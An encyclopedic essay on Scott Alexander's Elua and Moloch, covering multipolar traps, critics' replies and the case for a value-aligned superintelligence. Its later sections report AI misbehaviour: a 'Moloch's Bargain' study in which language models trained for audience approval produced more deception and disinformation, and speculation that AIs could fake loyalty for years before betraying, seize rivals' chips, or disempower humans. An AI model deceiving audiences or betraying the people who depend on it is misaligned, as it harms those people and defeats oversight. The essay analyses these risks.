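# Elua, Scott Alexander's god of human values

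## Who Elua is in Carey's novels and in Alexander's essays

Elua is a god in the Kushiel novels, a fantasy series that the American writer Jacqueline Carey began in 2001. In 2014 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, used him in two essays to personify human values and the cooperation that protects them. His opponent in the essays is Moloch, Alexander's name for competition that makes everyone give up something they value and leaves no one better off.

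Alexander argues that unchecked competition will sooner or later eliminate everything people care about, because those who sacrifice some of it gain an advantage over those who don't. He finds it partly mysterious that art and love have lasted this long. He doubts they can last much longer unless something stronger than all the competitors protects them, and he proposes a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human in practically every field) that shares human values.

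### The island of rats

Alexander explains the mechanism in the second of the two essays, "Meditations on Moloch", with a story about rats. The first rats to reach an unspoilt island have more food than they can eat, and they spend their free time making art. Each rat has a dozen children, and within a couple of generations the island holds ten thousand rats, as many as it can feed. From then on, some rats in every generation must die. One sect gives up art and spends the time scrounging for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, so it makes up slightly more of the next generation, and this continues until no rat makes art. Any sect that tries to bring art back dies out within a few generations.

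Even a small advantage is enough. If the artists leave nine surviving young for every ten that the scroungers leave, an island that starts out evenly split will have one artist to a hundred scroungers after about forty-four generations. This happens even if no rat dislikes art. A sect that limits itself to two offspring per couple loses out in the same way, as does a sect that rations its nuts to save the island's dwindling supply. Greedier rats outbreed the rationing sect, the nuts run out, and most of the rats starve.

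This is a multipolar trap, in which competitors can each gain by sacrificing a shared value, so all of them sacrifice it and end up worse off. They may be competing for survival, profit, or votes. One competitor finds a way to get more by giving up something else, and the rest must do the same or lose. Once they have, everyone's competitive position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. An observer with a god's-eye view could see that the remedy is for everyone to stop together, but no one inside the trap can make that happen by stopping alone.

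Alexander lists fourteen cases. A clothing manufacturer would like to pay his workers more, but cheaper rivals would bankrupt him. Countries spend heavily on missiles that sit in silos, because their neighbours do the same. In the last four cases, which include science and the US Congress, the competition is too weak to ruin anyone. It only causes waste, but nobody can fix it by changing their own behaviour. Alexander also grants that real evolution is less harsh than the rats' island. The island shows the trap in its pure form, but it doesn't establish how closely the world resembles it.

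The name Moloch comes from Allen Ginsberg's 1950s poem "Howl", in which a demon with skyscraper windows for eyes and armies for fingers devours a generation. Commentators often take the demon to be capitalism. Alexander thinks that is too narrow, and reads Moloch as the answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are when everyone hates them. He imagines a country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen would like the shocks to end, but none can safely be the first to stop. "Moloch" is the name for whatever keeps the shocks going. Alexander says explicitly that nobody believes in the demon, and that talking about the system as if it were a person makes it easier to notice that it isn't one.

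At the end of the essay, Alexander returns to the historical Moloch, the god whose worshippers burned their children in return for victory in war. Moloch always offers power in exchange for throwing what you love most into the fire. The rats took that deal, but their power lasted only until the other sects took it too.

### Carey's god

Carey's original Elua is a much stranger figure than Alexander's. *Counterfactual Christianity*, Dominique Beth Wilson's 2009 scholarly article on the religion of the novels, describes a Renaissance Europe in which Christianity never took hold. Jesus, here called Yeshua ben Yosef, dies on the cross and does not rise. His blood falls on the soil and mixes with Mary Magdalene's tears, and the Earth takes pity on them and carries the resulting child, Elua. Flowers bloom where he walks, but people fear him as a misbegotten son of the One God, and the King of Persia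 imprisons him. Eight angels leave heaven to join him.

After long wandering, Elua reaches a country, roughly France, whose people welcome him. He and the angels have children with them, and the land becomes Terre d'Ange, the land of angels, whose people live by the precept "Love as thou wilt". When the One God tries to entice Elua and the angels to join him in heaven, Elua cuts his own hand and lets it bleed on the ground. He answers that heaven, unlike him, is bloodless, and that he will go only to a better place, where his people can love and sing and grow, and their descendants can join them. The One God and the Earth make such a place for him. This refusal is the part of Carey's mythology closest to what Alexander later wanted from the name, a god who turns down perfection because it would contain nothing human.

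One of Elua's companions taught farming, another healing, and another the arts of sensual pleasure. Camael is a god of war. Kushiel served the One God as punisher and keeps that role in Terre d'Ange; J. G. Stinson, reviewing the trilogy for Strange Horizons in 2004, calls him the angel of justice and retribution. Kushiel leaves a red mote in the eye of the heroine, Phèdre nó Delaunay, which marks her as an *anguissette*, someone who experiences pain as pleasure. As a child she is sold to a house of courtesans, and a nobleman then buys her bond and trains her as a spy. Terre d'Ange follows the precept "Love as thou wilt", but it is also a monarchy with a hereditary nobility and bonded servants. Anyone who wants to use Elua as an emblem of liberalism has to overlook much of this.

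Alexander cites one book, *Kushiel's Avatar*. Its villain is the Mahrkagir, the "Conqueror of Death", who rules the country of Drujan and has inverted its Zoroastrian religion to worship the lord of darkness. Kirkus Reviews (2003) notes that invading armies have been torn to pieces there by seemingly magical means. Phèdre arrives in search of a kidnapped boy and realizes she can get in only if Joscelin, her lover and bodyguard, sells her into the Mahrkagir's harem. In the passage that Wilson quotes, Elua's presence fills her and shows her what he intends, she protests that it is too much, and the presence begins to withdraw. The magazine Reactor's reread of the novel also says that she decides to go only when she faces losing both Elua and Kushiel. The Mahrkagir abuses her every night. Because she can bear it, he lets her get close to him, and she kills him.

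Elua's side wins where armies had failed, which suits Alexander better than the way it wins. Phèdre prevails by infiltration, deceit and a killing, and the capacity for pain that makes this possible comes from Kushiel. Other people die for the victory, but how much Phèdre suffers for it is open to argument. A reviewer at Kara.Reviews complains that the ending lets her off lightly, and that only the deaths of the Mahrkagir and of the guards and harem women who helped her seem to trouble her.

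In Wilson's telling, Drujan afterwards returns to Ahura Mazda, its own lord of light, rather than converting to Elua.

### February 2014: the god who looks weak

Alexander first writes about Elua at the end of *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, published on 23 February 2014. The essay is a reply to a social-justice activist he calls Andrew Cord, who had mocked him for answering bad arguments with statistics. Cord held that politics is war, and that in a war you use every weapon you have, including lies and insults. Alexander replies that civilization consists of agreements to put such weapons down. In his example, Catholics and Protestants stop killing each other, then stop using the government against each other, and both sides gain enormously. He calls this habit of truce liberalism. He argues that it spreads because people want to join the communities that practise it,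 and gives its battle cry as "If you're nice, you can join our cuddle pile!"

Alexander's case against fighting dirty sounds weak, and he uses Elua to argue that it isn't. In his retelling of Carey's books, some tyrant or sorcerer always assumes that a god of flowers and free love will be easy to beat, harasses his followers, and is then defeated by Phèdre. Alexander calls Elua "terrifying". He admits he is somewhat reluctant to use fictional evidence, and he also simplifies the fiction. He presents every other god as a god of blood and fire, which leaves out the healers and farmers among Elua's own companions. A larger problem is that his example of winning without fighting dirty is a heroine who lies her way into a man's bed in order to kill him. Cord could have cited the same novel for the opposite view. Alexander's best reply would be that the man she kills, the Mahrkagir, had never joined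 any truce, so Phèdre didn't break one.

Alexander also draws on Mencius Moldbug, an enemy of liberalism. Moldbug is the pen name of Curtis Yarvin, a founder of neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and equality. He had compared the leftward drift of modern history to Cthulhu, the sleeping god of H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, who "may swim slowly" but "only swims left". The left won the English Civil War, the American Revolution, the American Civil War and both world wars, and an average segregationist voter of 1963 would have been on the far fringe by 2008. Alexander accepts this pattern but, unlike Moldbug, thinks it is good. Cord thinks liberalism is toothless and has not noticed its power. Carey and Moldbug both see that power as ancient and frightening, but they disagree about whether it is good or evil.

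Moldbug's list of victories may show that liberal societies tend to win, and it carries some weight because he had no wish to flatter liberals. But every item on the list is a war or revolution won by armies, while Alexander says in the same essay that liberalism does not conquer by fire and sword. The list is therefore poor evidence that liberal societies win by being nice.

### July 2014: the god of humans

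Five months later, on 30 July, Alexander published "Meditations on Moloch", and Elua returns in its eighth and last part. Alexander describes a universe that hangs between alien gods: Moloch, Cthulhu, and Gnon, a neoreactionary name for the natural and social laws that punish societies which ignore them. He places Elua somewhere in the same darkness. Elua is still the god of flowers and free love, but Alexander adds "all soft and fragile things", art, science, philosophy, love, and the title of the February essay. He then sums Elua up as "a god of humans".

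The list repeats one from a page earlier, in part VII, where Alexander says the present rulers of the universe would destroy art, science, love, philosophy and consciousness, so Elua now stands for the things Moloch would destroy. In February he stood for a way of treating opponents, which a community could have followed without caring about art at all.

One speech appears in both essays almost word for word. A scoffer laughs at a god who commands no hell-monsters and no killing machines, and expects an easy win. The scoffer is Cord in the February essay and the other gods on their dark thrones in the July one. This changes the argument more than the similar wording suggests. Cord is a person, so he can see the benefits of a truce and join it, but the dark gods stand for processes such as evolution and market competition, which can't agree to one.

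Perhaps for this reason, the Elua of the July essay is less sure of himself than the Elua of February, who needed no help and left too little of his enemies' city to bury them in. In July he is "still here", though no one knows exactly how, and his opponents keep meeting with unfortunate accidents, which is a milder form of the February boast. By the end of the essay, Alexander says that only another god can kill Moloch, and that humans have one on their side but he needs their help.

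### Three meanings

Alexander uses the name Elua for three things across the two essays. The first is what people value: art, science, philosophy, and love. The second is the set of cooperative norms that protect those things, such as toleration and honest argument. The third is a power that does not exist yet and would enforce human values against all competitors. Elsewhere in the July essay, Alexander calls this power a Gardener.

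Readers have picked up different meanings. *Eldritch Analogies*, an index page on the forum LessWrong that collects divine names for impersonal forces, describes Elua as "the ally of humanity". An ally is someone other than oneself, so this fits the third meaning better than the first. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) takes Elua to stand for liberalism, niceness and respect for boundaries. He had glossed the name simply as "goodness" in an earlier essay of the same series.

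The difference matters because the norms can survive even if the values disappear. Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who want above all to make paperclips. They are kind, honest and scrupulously law-abiding, but also cleverer and better organised than everyone else, and over some decades they come to own most of the future through fair dealing alone. People with other tastes keep large, secure backyards, and nearly all the rest of the universe becomes paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this outcome is a catastrophic waste, even though liberal norms have survived. If the norms were reduced further, to respect for property and properly passed laws, even the backyards might end up without love or beauty. Someone who cares about such things needs enough power to preserve them.

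Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, admires Alexander's essay but thinks the second meaning conflates being civil, which means keeping the rules of a shared society, with being nice, which means being pleasant to be around. The rules often require unpleasantness. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from going easy on one another. A court needs a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each press their side as hard as the rules allow, because the judge learns more that way. Bad research goes unchallenged when scientists find it uncollegial to attack a colleague's paper. Civilization depends on punishing those who break its norms, and a culture of niceness makes punishing them harder.

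This reading of Alexander is only half fair. His essay is rather rude to Cord, and he wants people who use dishonest statistics cast out of the company of reasonable people. The rule he defends forbids lies, insults and harassment, and a lawyer or a reviewer can be relentless without doing any of these. Alfour's criticism applies mostly to the label, but some real difference remains, because Alexander forbids insults and Alfour is willing to be unpleasant whenever defending a norm seems to call for it.

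The antitrust example supports a stronger objection than the one Alfour draws from it. Alexander's clothing manufacturers are stuck because they cannot get a guarantee that none of them will undercut the others. With that guarantee, their workers might earn more, but their customers might also face a cartel, which is why antitrust law forbids agreements on prices. Cooperation among competitors can therefore serve or harm the things people care about, and we cannot tell which from the norm of cooperating alone. We have to judge the agreement by its effect on those things, which are Elua in the first sense. The three meanings fit together only if the values are the standard and the norms and the future power are two proposed ways of meeting it.

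The two proposals also differ more than their shared name suggests. The kind of norms Alexander praised in February work among parties who can each leave or retaliate, whereas the power he called for in July would tolerate no rivals. Carey kept these roles separate. Her Elua claimed no province of his own and ruled by a precept that tells people to love as they choose, while Kushiel did the punishing.

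## Why Elua has survived so far

Near the end of "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander says Elua is "still here" and "No one knows exactly how". This is a little odd, because earlier in the essay he gives four reasons why competition hasn't yet destroyed everything people value. He calls three bad reasons and the fourth, coordination, a good one. He doesn't explain the labels, but the three bad reasons all depend on circumstances that can change without anyone choosing to change them.

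### The four restraints

The first restraint is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the animals that find it have more food than they can eat. Then others arrive and breed until the carcass is gone and the animals are hungry again. Alexander thinks people today have a similar surplus because wealth has grown much faster than population. They can spend time on music or philosophy without losing out to people who spend all their time on survival. He calls this period "the dream time", a name he takes from the economist Robin Hanson.

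The second reason is physical limitations. A slaveowner who gave his slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them, so cruelty is profitable only up to a point. Alexander cites the historian John Moes, who argued that ancient slaveowners often paid wages and let slaves buy their freedom, because an owner can't easily tell whether a skilled slave is slacking. According to Moes, slaveholders in the American South kept trying similar schemes and profited from them, but racist officials cracked down on the practice.

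By this account, coordination in the South kept the cruelty going after milder treatment had begun to be more profitable, which is awkward for Alexander. The economics is also in dispute. The economic historian Robert Fogel found Southern slavery efficient, and if he was right, the physical limits on cruelty did not rule out whipping.

Alexander calls the third restraint utility maximization, meaning that some competitions reward the winner for serving people. His example is an Ethiopian plantation that sells coffee to Americans and is competing with other plantations to survive. Its owner would sacrifice anything for an advantage, but Americans won't buy bad coffee and Ethiopians won't pick it for bad pay. He therefore has to look for ways to please both his customers and his workers, even if he doesn't care about them.

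A coffee plantation owner has to please his customers and workers only while his profit depends on it. If he finds a pesticide that raises the yield but makes customers sick, he can use it as long as neither they nor the regulators know. If a baby boom leaves five workers competing for every job, he can cut wages. If someone invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, he can dismiss all the pickers. If the plantation destroys a rare bird's habitat, the bird has no protection unless enough customers or workers care about it. Alexander thinks elections work the same way. Shorter prison terms might be good policy, but a politician who supports them will take the blame for the first released prisoner who kills someone.

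The fourth restraint, coordination, consists of agreements and some means of enforcing them. Governments enforce agreements, but so do students who shun cheats. Alexander admits that the people who run such institutions compete for jobs and status themselves, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own. His "No one knows exactly how" makes sense here, because even if enforcement protects what people value, that doesn't explain why the enforcers do their job. He also expects technology to weaken all four restraints.

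### Truces without an enforcer

*In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* had already suggested two ways people come to cooperate when no authority makes them. Alexander calls one "reciprocal communitarianism". People cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate in return, and those who do this prosper together. Everyone else must accept their rules or fall behind. He offers his own blog as a small example. People can go to a forum where strangers insult them, or they can come to his, where they must be honest and not be jerks.

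He calls the other "divine grace". When Alexander, who is pro-choice, lived in Ireland, he had a Christian friend who opposed abortion. She thought he shared responsibility for killing millions of babies, and he thought she shared responsibility for the needless suffering of millions of women. Yet she invited him to dinner, and he sent her a nice card. He also cites the English and German soldiers who climbed out of their trenches to celebrate Christmas together during the First World War. Alexander considered calling this "spontaneous order" but decided the phrase would only make him feel he had explained it. He says only that people inherit a norm and manage not to ruin it, partly by punishing the occasional person who breaks it.

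The dinner is weaker evidence than Alexander suggests, since Irish police would have investigated a poisoning. The Christmas truce is better evidence, because the soldiers' superiors wanted them to shoot, but the soldiers resumed fighting and the war lasted until 1918. His most useful example is a Republican politician's claim that an opponent had voted with President Obama's economic policies 97 percent of the time, when the figure covered votes of every kind. The claim was a lie, but the politician misrepresented a real number instead of inventing one. Alexander infers that even liars feel the norm against lying.

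Alexander also says that grace has limits. Jews who resisted the Nazis without violence mostly failed, and he concludes that liberal restraint is a good idea only once a society has some civilization. Grace may therefore help explain why existing cooperation lasts, but it does little to explain how enemies begin to cooperate.

### The fish farms

Alexander's favourite illustration of a trap comes from his earlier critique of libertarianism. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and in clean water each would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. If nobody filters the waste, each farm loses $1,000 and earns nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everybody runs one, each farm earns $700. If a single owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699.

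An owner who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. In Alexander's story, the other owners see the first defector's gains and switch off their filters too, until everyone's profit is back to zero. They then sign a pact to use filters, but one owner stops complying and the cycle repeats.

If the owners had to decide only once, that would settle it. But they share the lake month after month, and Alexander doesn't work out what difference this makes. Suppose that everyone filters until someone stops, and that after a single defection nobody ever filters again. Let *d* be the value an owner puts on a dollar next month compared with a dollar now. Filtering forever is worth 700 + 700*d* + 700*d*² and so on, which adds up to 700/(1 − *d*). Defecting brings in $999 once and nothing afterwards. Filtering is at least as good as defecting when

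700/(1 − *d*) ≥ 999,

which means that *d* must be at least 299/999, or about 0.30. An owner would have to value next month's dollar at less than 30 cents before cheating paid, and few businesses are that impatient.

This result depends on three assumptions. The others must notice the defection, and a neighbour who loses $1 out of $700 may blame the weather. The cheat must also believe their threat to stop filtering. His cheating costs each neighbour $1 a month, while punishing him this way costs each of them $699, so he may reasonably expect them not to do it. Finally, no outsider can arrive who is immune to the threat, such as an investor who buys a farm, runs it without a filter for a month and sells it. The artistic rats had a worse problem than any of these, because they couldn't withhold anything the scroungers needed.

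### Slightly unselfish people

One libertarian reply to Alexander is that he assumes people are more selfish than they are. If he assumed they were 95 percent selfish instead of 100, the reply argues, they could escape most of his traps. One of these traps is a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks and kill anyone who objects. Somebody there would say over dinner that the rules were mad, the family would refuse to kill him, and each of them would tell a few friends. This would work where families can trust each other, but not where the state has informers within them.

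The same critic would have the fish farmers sign a contract that binds them only if everyone signs, with a court to fine any owner who cheats. A fine of more than $299 a month would solve the problem of the unbelievable threat, because it hurts the cheat and leaves the other filters running. But a court-enforced contract is what Alexander means by coordination, so the two disagree less on this point than it seems. The critic also concedes that one stubborn owner might refuse to sign until the others paid him. A court would then have to decide whether he had any right to pollute the lake.

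Without a court, a little unselfishness wouldn't lead an owner making a one-time decision to install a filter. The filter costs him $299, after subtracting the damage it saves him, and saves the other farms $999 between them. He would therefore install it out of kindness only if he valued a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents or more. If he valued it at five cents, the other farms' savings would be worth only about $50 to him.

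A little public spirit achieves much more when people use it to punish polluters. If each of the 999 neighbours gives up 30 cents a month to make life difficult for a polluter, and every dollar they spend costs him a dollar, he loses $299.70 a month and no longer gains by polluting. Each neighbour could still save money by letting the others pay, but only 30 cents a month. This supports the critic's optimism, though it depends more on people's willingness to punish than on their niceness.

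The critic ends by reversing Alexander's myth, arguing that we are Elua and have been killing Molochs for centuries by inventing rules and institutions, without help from a superintelligence. The critic leaves two exceptions unsolved: badly designed superintelligence, and a population of human minds copied onto computers, which could multiply as fast as someone could supply the hardware.

### Meanness by agreement

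Two years after the Moloch essay, Alexander wrote about punishment himself in *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016). He says some meanness is necessary, such as refusing to give a habitual drunk driver his licence back. It is easier to excuse when a community has agreed on it and applies it by known rules. A national tax is tolerable, but it would be anarchy if anyone with an idea for a social programme could rob his neighbours to pay for it. A libel court is likewise better than a man who gathers his friends and beats up whoever has offended him.

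Alexander sees two advantages in force that people have agreed on through law. People can predict it, so they know how to avoid it. It should also be rarer, because a single angry person can start a beating, while a law needs something like a majority. As a Jew, he would be frightened to hear that skinheads were attacking Jews in dark alleys, but not that they were collecting signatures for a petition to expel the Jews, because he would expect almost nobody to sign.

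Alexander calls this a minimum test, since plenty of legal things have been wicked, and he admits his safety still depends on the skinheads not persuading 51 percent of the population. A bill of rights raises that threshold but doesn't remove the problem. Counting how often meanness happens also leaves out how much harm each instance does. Taxes take far more money than thieves do, and a majority that agrees to persecute someone can do it more thoroughly than any gang. The Southern officials who, on Moes's account, stopped slaveholders from freeing slaves would have passed Alexander's test. Coordination gives a community more power to protect whatever its members value, even if it is terrible.

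### Is Elua winning?

Zvi Mowshowitz gives the most cheerful answer to Alexander in *Moloch Hasn't Won* (2019). He complains that Moloch gets a whole meditation while Elua, who has been beating him throughout human history, gets a few lines. He then argues that most of Alexander's fourteen traps are fairly weak in practice. He points out that poison doesn't keep turning up in coffee, few employers pay only the minimum wage, local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike, and most people die of something other than cancer. Science has serious problems, but scientists have exposed many of them and are improving their statistics. He doesn't defend Congress, though he says he can imagine a worse one, and he admits that his defence of education is something of a cop-out.

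Mowshowitz thinks that people who despair treat every competition as perfect, so that anyone who doesn't make a sacrifice for some advantage must lose to someone who does. He denies that the world works like that. "If someone has consistently good luck, it ain't luck", he says, and he thinks the useful question is how Elua keeps arranging those unfortunate accidents. He makes an exception for advanced AI and other very strong optimizers, against which he thinks the usual defences won't be enough.

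His best point is that people had many things worth having even before they escaped the Malthusian trap, when population kept pace with the food supply. Spare resources (the whale) may explain why there is so much art now, but they can't be the only reason art exists.

The list itself is weaker evidence. Several items on it are examples of restraints Alexander himself described. Regulators and worried customers help keep poison out of coffee, and he had said that the immune system holds cancer back. Other items are out of date. Mowshowitz took comfort from how long the United States had been complaining that its allies spent too little on defence, but European military budgets have risen sharply since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. His proverb about luck is also open to survivorship bias. If most civilizations eventually fell into a fatal trap, the people in one that hadn't yet would still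 look back on a long run of good luck.

In a sequel, *Perfect Competition*, Alexander begins to answer his own question. He argues that perfect competition would destroy all value except the one thing people were competing over. Value remains, so competition must be imperfect. Economists would object to the first step. In their model of perfect competition, many sellers offer identical goods, buyers know everything, and new firms can enter freely. This removes the sellers' extra profit, but coffee drinkers still enjoy cheap coffee. The second step is sound if we accept the first, but it doesn't explain what keeps competition imperfect.

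### Slack

Alexander gave his own later answer in *Studies On Slack* (2020). He borrows the word "slack" from Mowshowitz to mean freedom from competition, which he now treats as Moloch's equal and complement. He imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts, which are useless until an animal has all of them, and each part makes the animal eat 1 percent more. If competition is fierce, any animal with one part dies out. But if some animals live for a while in a place with spare food, where competition is weaker, their descendants may eventually acquire all three parts and then outcompete the blind animals everywhere.

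No animal can give itself slack, and neither can a scientist whose job is reviewed every year. Five fashionable papers will look better at the review than the first third of a great discovery. But a university can give its researchers tenure, and it has a reason to, because it competes with other universities for fame. Similarly, employees might prefer office politics to work, but a company that lets them play politics will lose its customers to one that doesn't. Competition between groups can therefore select rules that limit competition within them, though Alexander doesn't promise that it will, since politics and resistance to change often get in the way.

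This works only if the group has shared rules and punishes those who break them. Foxes have neither, so they breed until they have eaten most of the rabbits, and then they starve. Scientists once divided a population of insects into groups and killed off any group that grew too large. They hoped the survivors would evolve to have fewer young, but the insects evolved to eat each other's young instead.

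The cannibal insects suggest that competition between groups can only partly explain Elua's survival. It favours whatever helps a group win, and kindness among members is only one way to do that. An army may have excellent rules against theft in its ranks and still sack a city. Alexander suspects, in what he calls ungrounded historical speculation, that the strongest societies need some internal conflict, and he quotes Graham Greene's remark that bloody Renaissance Italy produced Michelangelo while peaceful Switzerland produced the cuckoo clock. Nothing competes with the human world as a whole, so competition between groups also cannot select good rules for it.

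### Whether to trust Elua's record

In the essay where he glosses Elua as goodness, Carlsmith notices a tension in Alexander's view. Alexander deeply distrusts nature, yet he also seems to credit goodness with "some mysterious but fearsome power of its own", which people might begin to trust just a little. If goodness is only one set of preferences among many, it's unclear why it should have an advantage over a preference for paperclips. Carlsmith still suspects that strength favours goodness in various ways, and he thinks the question of how badly goodness competes needs evidence.

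Part of the advantage may be that nearly all the competitors so far have been human. The plantation has to please human customers and pickers, and Alexander's truces spread because people like living under them. Anyone who wanted to fill the world with paperclips would need help from people who already hold human values, so those values have had a large advantage over paperclips without needing any special power.

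*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes a similar argument about states. Even autocrats need officials to carry out their orders and a public that complies. The paper regards much of the good that states do as a by-product of this dependence, and argues that AI could end the dependence by doing the work instead. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about institutions that protect people by ensuring that an AI would suffer losses in a conflict: they last only if those losses stay large compared with what the AI can produce.

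Elua's long survival is good evidence that people who need one another can usually find a way to cooperate, even when the incentives are poor. It is much weaker evidence about how people act once they no longer need others. A coffee planter may have treated his pickers decently for thirty years, but he needed them that whole time, and he might treat them differently once a robot can pick the coffee.

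## The argument for a Gardener over the universe

Alexander ends "Meditations on Moloch" by asking his readers to help Elua. He means that they should help to build a superintelligence that shares human values and can rule everything. He calls such a power a Gardener, because a single gardener can decide what grows where and pull up whatever threatens the rest. He doesn't set his argument out in steps, but it amounts to six:

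1. Unchecked competition destroys every value that anyone can trade for an advantage.
2. Technology removes the restraints that have so far kept competition from doing this.
3. Submitting to Gnon, the neoreactionaries' god of natural law, won't save us.
4. Walling off one well-run society won't save us either, because outsiders still compete with it.
5. Only a single power over everything can therefore protect human values.
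6. A superintelligence could be that power, and the first one may pull far enough ahead to suppress all rivals.

His account of the danger holds up better than his remedy.

### 1. Competition

Alexander thinks competitors will keep making sacrifices until they have nothing left to trade. He expects this to end in one of two ways. Either people build a superintelligence that pursues some arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, or human minds copied onto computers compete so fiercely that they edit out their love of art and of each other, and finally their consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested that even someone who wanted to give the universe to superior machines could keep one galaxy for humans. Alexander replies that competition never spares anything, just as cancer cells don't spare the lungs even though the body needs them.

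Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected in a short reply, *Moloch*, that this depends on how the competition is scored. Suppose a politician has ten units of effort to divide between looking good and governing well. If each unit spent on looking good wins two votes and each unit spent on governing well wins one, the best plan is to spend all ten on looking good. If votes equal the units spent on one multiplied by the units spent on the other, the best plan is five of each, and a politician who neglects either gets no votes. The second kind of competition preserves both, but only because winning requires both, and the rats on the island didn't need art to compete.

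In a dialogue written in answer to Alexander, a character named Carl instead blames most suffering on Mot, a Canaanite god of death who stands for the technology we lack. He blames Mot for every incurable disease and for the absence of flying cars. His friend Allen finds this silly, because nothing is holding technology back and inventing things is just hard. Carl agrees, and says the same is true of cooperation. He says discord is the normal condition, and people escape it by inventing things like the limited liability company, which he thinks did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine. Alexander once looked down on Las Vegas from a tall building and felt that he was seeing Moloch, but Carl sees thousands of employees there working harder than they need to.

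Carl is right that there is no enemy to kill, and that people usually improve cooperation a piece at a time. But his diagnosis doesn't fit the rats, which already had art and lost it through competition. A society can lack a good institution because nobody has invented it, or lose one because keeping it is too great a competitive disadvantage. Alexander's first premise requires only that the second happen often enough.

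### 2. Technology

Physical limits are the easiest restraint for technology to remove. A slaveowner could give his slaves stimulants instead of sleep and track runaways by GPS, or replace them all with robots. Alexander's other example is Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members have as many children as they can. They calculated that if they started at 2 percent of the population and had eight children per family while everyone else had two, they would be half the population within three generations. They also admit that 80 percent of very religious children leave the church. If Quiverfull children left at that rate, an average of only 1.6 of each couple's eight would stay to replace the two parents, and the movement would shrink. Copied minds would not have this problem, since each copy would start with the original's beliefs and need no upbringing.

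Armstrong points out that technology also spreads information. If a coffee plantation uses a pesticide that makes people ill, "our food is harming us" is an easy story to publicise, and better science would make the harm easier to prove. This is a good answer as long as the people who learn the truth can do something about it. Customers can stop buying the coffee, but pickers who have lost their jobs to a robot may be well informed and still have no way to respond.

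*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the case of the coffee robot to the whole economy. Wages have made up about 60 percent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending about 70 percent. People can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays them to work. If AI does the work, they lose their wages and much of their influence as customers. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and companies that replace people can use their profits to influence the laws that might have stopped them. Firms also have less reason to train people for jobs they expect to automate. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A war or a ban could interrupt progress, but the pressure to replace people would return when it resumed.

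El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small part of this story. They had two modest language models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts about real products, election candidates and news. A third model, playing twenty people, compared pairs of messages and voted for the better one. El and Zou then trained Qwen and Llama on the winners. In a second version, they also trained the two models to predict the audience's comments.

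After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5 percent of the time. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content for each model and training method. Of the 20 rates, 18 went up, even though they had told the models to be truthful.

The details fit the idea of a bargain less well. After the first kind of training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, yet the pitches won just over half their contests. Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. In the run with the 6.3 percent gain, deception rose by 5.7 percent.

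Real people did prefer the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. But neither they nor the simulated shoppers ever received the product, so they couldn't return it, warn their friends or sue. The experiment is good evidence that training for approval can teach a model to deceive without anyone asking it to, but much weaker evidence of how profitable deception is once buyers find out.

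Steven Byrnes, commenting under Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy*, suggests that even cooperation may lose its power as a restraint. A human who wants allies must charm them or share the spoils. An AI could instead make more copies of itself, perhaps on chips seized from its rivals. Humans can also trust each other partly because few people can fake loyalty for years while waiting for the right moment to betray someone, but AIs may be more patient. AIs could try to build trust by showing each other their code, but Byrnes doesn't see how one could prove that it was running the code it showed.

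Carl Shulman replied that two AIs could openly build a third to carry out their agreement, then take turns handing over their resources to it in small instalments. If this works, technology may give AIs a stronger kind of cooperation just as the older kind fails. That cooperation wouldn't help humans much unless they had something to contribute to the agreement.

### 3. Submission to Gnon

Nick Land, a neoreactionary philosopher, recommends obeying nature. He thinks modern societies defy it when they support people who can't support themselves or allow their culture to decay, and that decline is their punishment. Alexander answers that a society that follows the rules of survival may outlive its neighbours for a while, but the same competition will later destroy it. He says Land has overlooked the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent at any level of intelligence can have almost any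 goal. Whatever wins the competition may therefore care about nothing we would recognise as good.

A neoreactionary could reply that our values don't deserve protecting. *If you are still wondering about NRx... (on dark vitalism and accelerationism)* (2014) quotes a version of this argument, which holds that the continued growth of biological or civilizational complexity has objective value, that serving Gnon is the best way to secure it, and that human values are by-products of natural selection. Love would then matter only when it helped that growth. But a taste for complexity is just as much a product of natural selection as love is, so their origin gives us no reason to prefer complexity. We can also wish evolution hadn't produced some things, such as Alexander's example of a wasp that paralyses a caterpillar and lays eggs in it so that the young can eat it alive.

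*Rat King 1518*, an essay critical of Alexander, defends Land more carefully. On its reading, Land has found a way around the orthogonality thesis. An agent can look at what its situation allows and adopt whichever goal leaves it freest to act, rather than choosing a goal first and then looking for the means. For instance, people first made money to spend it, and then some began to make money for its own sake. This may well describe how runaway processes grow, but it doesn't give anyone who loves music a reason to side with them. The essay itself describes the method as available to "any runaway process, including Moloch".

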